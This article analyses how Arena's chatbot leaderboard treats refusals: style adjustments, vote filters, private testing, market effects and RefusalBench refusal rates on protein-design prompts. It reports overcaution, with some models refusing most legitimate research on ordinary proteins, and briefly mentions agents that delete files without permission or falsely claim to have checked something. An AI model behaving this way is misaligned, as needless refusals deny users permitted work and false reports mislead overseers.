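Even if the figures are right, they are a sensitivity test of how much the ranking depends on one group of votes, not a corrected ranking. Movva and colleagues describe the exercise as excluding misaligned preferences, but they swapped the votes instead of dropping them, which doubles the effect for an average chatbot. Claude's gain would have been nearer 55 points if they had dropped the votes.

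Because the refusal feature does not depend on the prompt, developers who expected Arena to swap labels this way could also climb the leaderboard by refusing harmless requests. Before correcting the ranking, someone would have to judge which refusals were justified and decide what the leaderboard is for. If it is supposed to show which answers users prefer, the original votes were already correct.

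### What Arena adjusts for

Arena does adjust its scores for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the method, which adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z measures how far the two answers differ in length or in their number of headings, lists or bold phrases. LMSYS estimates each γ from the votes, so style can account for some of a chatbot's wins and r reflects what remains. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, and none of the others exceeded 0.031. After the adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth place to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th, while GPT-4o mini fell from sixth to 11th.

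Refusals tend to be short, so the length term also offsets some of the votes they lose. If LMSYS standardised the features, a refusal two standard deviations shorter than the competing answer would regain about 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale. Ethical refusals trailed by about 1.8 in Pasch's data, so most of the penalty would remain.

LMSYS suggested that words associated with refusal could be another feature, but did not include them. There is no sign that Arena has added them since. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for July to December 2025 and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* from late April to 26 October 2026 list many changes, but no adjustment for refusals and no filter for unsafe prompts. Arena's evaluation policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on 30 April 2026, mentions neither.

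Arena does remove other kinds of vote. In July 2025 it strengthened two filters. One limits repeats of very common prompts and removes around 10% of votes, and the other targets prompts that try to reveal which chatbot is answering. That September it began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. It also began filtering out image requests that users had mistakenly sent to text chatbots. A chatbot that can't make images has to decline such a request or pretend to fulfil it, so this filter removes some votes against technical refusals. Neither changelog lists an equivalent filter for ethical refusals.

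Arena could easily add a refusal feature. In May 2026 it added two features to correct biases in votes from a new source, ordinary chats converted into comparisons. One bias favoured the answer on the left, and the other favoured chatbots from the same organisation as the chatbot that wrote the earlier replies.

But a refusal feature would absorb the average penalty for refusing, whatever the request. A chatbot that wouldn't explain how to "kill" a frozen program would then lose little for refusing. To penalise that refusal and excuse the phishing one, Arena would need a separate judgement of each request. It did something similar for accuracy in July 2026, when it launched a leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account as well as votes. Its Alignment Index, from October, covers agents that delete files without permission or falsely claim to have checked something, a different problem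 from how voters treat refusals.

### Training and testing for Arena

Under Arena's April 2026 policy, developers may enter several anonymous versions of an unreleased model and see the scores privately. Arena also gives them conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They argue that a developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best score gets an inflated result, because the best score is partly luck.

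LMArena replied that the effect is small, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes arrive. That estimate covers gains from luck, but if the versions really differ in how often they refuse, the advantage of refusing less won't fade, because new voters will reward it too. A developer who always releases the highest-scoring version could therefore end up with a chatbot that refuses less, even if nobody intended that.

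Singh and colleagues also tested how much a developer could gain by training on Arena data. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, an AI company, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. To check for broader improvement, the researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

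| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign that developers can overfit to Arena, improving on prompts like Arena's without improving in general.

LMArena correctly objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as the judge, with no human votes, so the result doesn't show that anyone could gain 112% on Arena. Singh and colleagues had pointed out that ArenaHard's results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's rankings, but a correlation across existing chatbots may not hold for a chatbot trained on the same kind of prompt. Still, the experiment is decent evidence that training on Arena data helps with similar prompts. Old data is also more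 useful because users repeat prompts. Of the December 2024 prompts that Singh and colleagues examined, 7.3% appeared again word for word the next month.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

Singh and colleagues did not measure refusals, so their experiment provides little evidence about them. ArenaHard's prompts test expertise and problem-solving, and probably few of them invite a refusal. In Pasch's comparison, GPT-4o also marked ethical refusals down much less than Arena's voters did. If the Arena data had made the model more willing to write phishing emails, this test would probably have missed most of the resulting gain in votes.

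### Where risky requests go

A chatbot that refuses may lose users as well as votes. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena data to estimate a discrete choice model, a way to infer from people's choices how much they value different options. Their model covers whether people make safe or risky requests and which chatbot gives them the best response, given that a chatbot may refuse.

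Kireyev and Vitorino found that proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open models, but also refused more. These refusals let weaker open models compete for risky requests, which makes the market less concentrated. They conclude that making every chatbot follow the same moderation policy could increase concentration in favour of the proprietary models.

As an invented example, suppose a proprietary model's answers are worth 2 to users, an open model's are worth 1 and a refusal is worth 0. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the proprietary model gets 73% of the requests that both answer. If 10% of requests are risky and only the open model answers them, the proprietary model gets 27% of those, and its overall share falls to 68%. If a uniform policy allowed both models to answer risky requests, its share would return to 73%. If a uniform policy banned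 those answers and everyone with a risky request left, it would have 73% of the remaining market.

These market shares are predictions. Arena's users don't pay for the chatbots or choose which two answer, so their votes don't measure how price or habit would affect their choice outside the site. Someone who votes against a refusal may also keep using the chatbot that refused because it is better at other tasks.

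The result also complicates the case for strict refusals. If a person can take the phishing request to a weaker chatbot, a refusal prevents less harm than it seems to, although the weaker chatbot may write a worse email. A uniform ban would make switching harder, but it would also strengthen companies that already lead the market. Kireyev and Vitorino treat this as a trade-off between safety and market concentration, and use their model to find the policies that best balance the two.

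### How much chatbots differ

Developers had not converged on low refusal rates by May 2026, as one might expect them to have done if rankings strongly rewarded answering everything. That month, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about designing proteins. The prompts covered 47 research tasks in three versions each. One version concerned an ordinary human protein, another a protein from a dangerous microbe, and the third a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated microbes. A separate set of 15 prompts openly asked for help causing harm. The table shows how often seven of the models refused.

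| Model | Ordinary proteins | Most dangerous targets | All 141 prompts | Openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
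| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

A model's overall refusal rate is a poor guide to its safety. Kimi refused nearly everything, including legitimate research on ordinary proteins, while Llama refused almost nothing, even when the prompt openly asked for help causing harm. Grok distinguished best between ordinary and dangerous targets. Pressure from Arena's voters would do some good if it made Kimi behave more like Grok, but it would do harm if it made Grok behave more like Llama.

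The prompts cover one narrow subject, so the rates don't carry over to phishing or erotic fiction. The rates also measure each company's service, which may include filters outside the model. Weidener and colleagues suspect that Anthropic uses such a filter, because 99.8% of its models' refusals cited safety policy.

Refusing these prompts would also lower a model's Arena score very little. If they made up 1% of the requests there, the difference between Kimi's refusal rate and Llama's would change the score by only two or three points. Developers could therefore pay attention to Arena and still differ widely in how often their models refuse. At least one developer did become stricter in an area where voters were unlikely to reward it. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 33% of the prompts about ordinary proteins, while Opus 4.7 refused 77%.

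### Whether developers refused less to gain rank

The incentive exists whether or not any developer has acted on it. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the clearest case of a developer tuning a chatbot for Arena. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said in a podcast interview that the released version had no such tuning and therefore ranked lower (also quoted in Willison, 2025).

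Neither statement mentions refusals. Voters also reward length and formatting, so Meta could have tuned Maverick for Arena without changing what it refused. Maverick fell five places in Movva and colleagues' recalculation, which would be consistent with a chatbot that seldom refused, but the fall doesn't show why it seldom refused. Maverick may have fallen partly because stricter chatbots rose past it.

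Developers also have other reasons to reduce refusals. Weidener and colleagues note that companies openly compete to show that their new models refuse fewer acceptable requests. A company that stopped its chatbot from refusing to explain how to "kill" a frozen program would gain votes on Arena even if it had never looked at the leaderboard. A fall in refusals followed by a rise in rank therefore does not prove that the company was trying to improve its rank.

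Records of Arena's private tests could provide better evidence, because they would show whether developers regularly released the versions that refused least and withdrew stricter ones that were otherwise just as good. Researchers would also need to check which requests the released versions had started to answer, because the pattern would look much the same whether the models had stopped refusing harmless questions or had started writing phishing emails.
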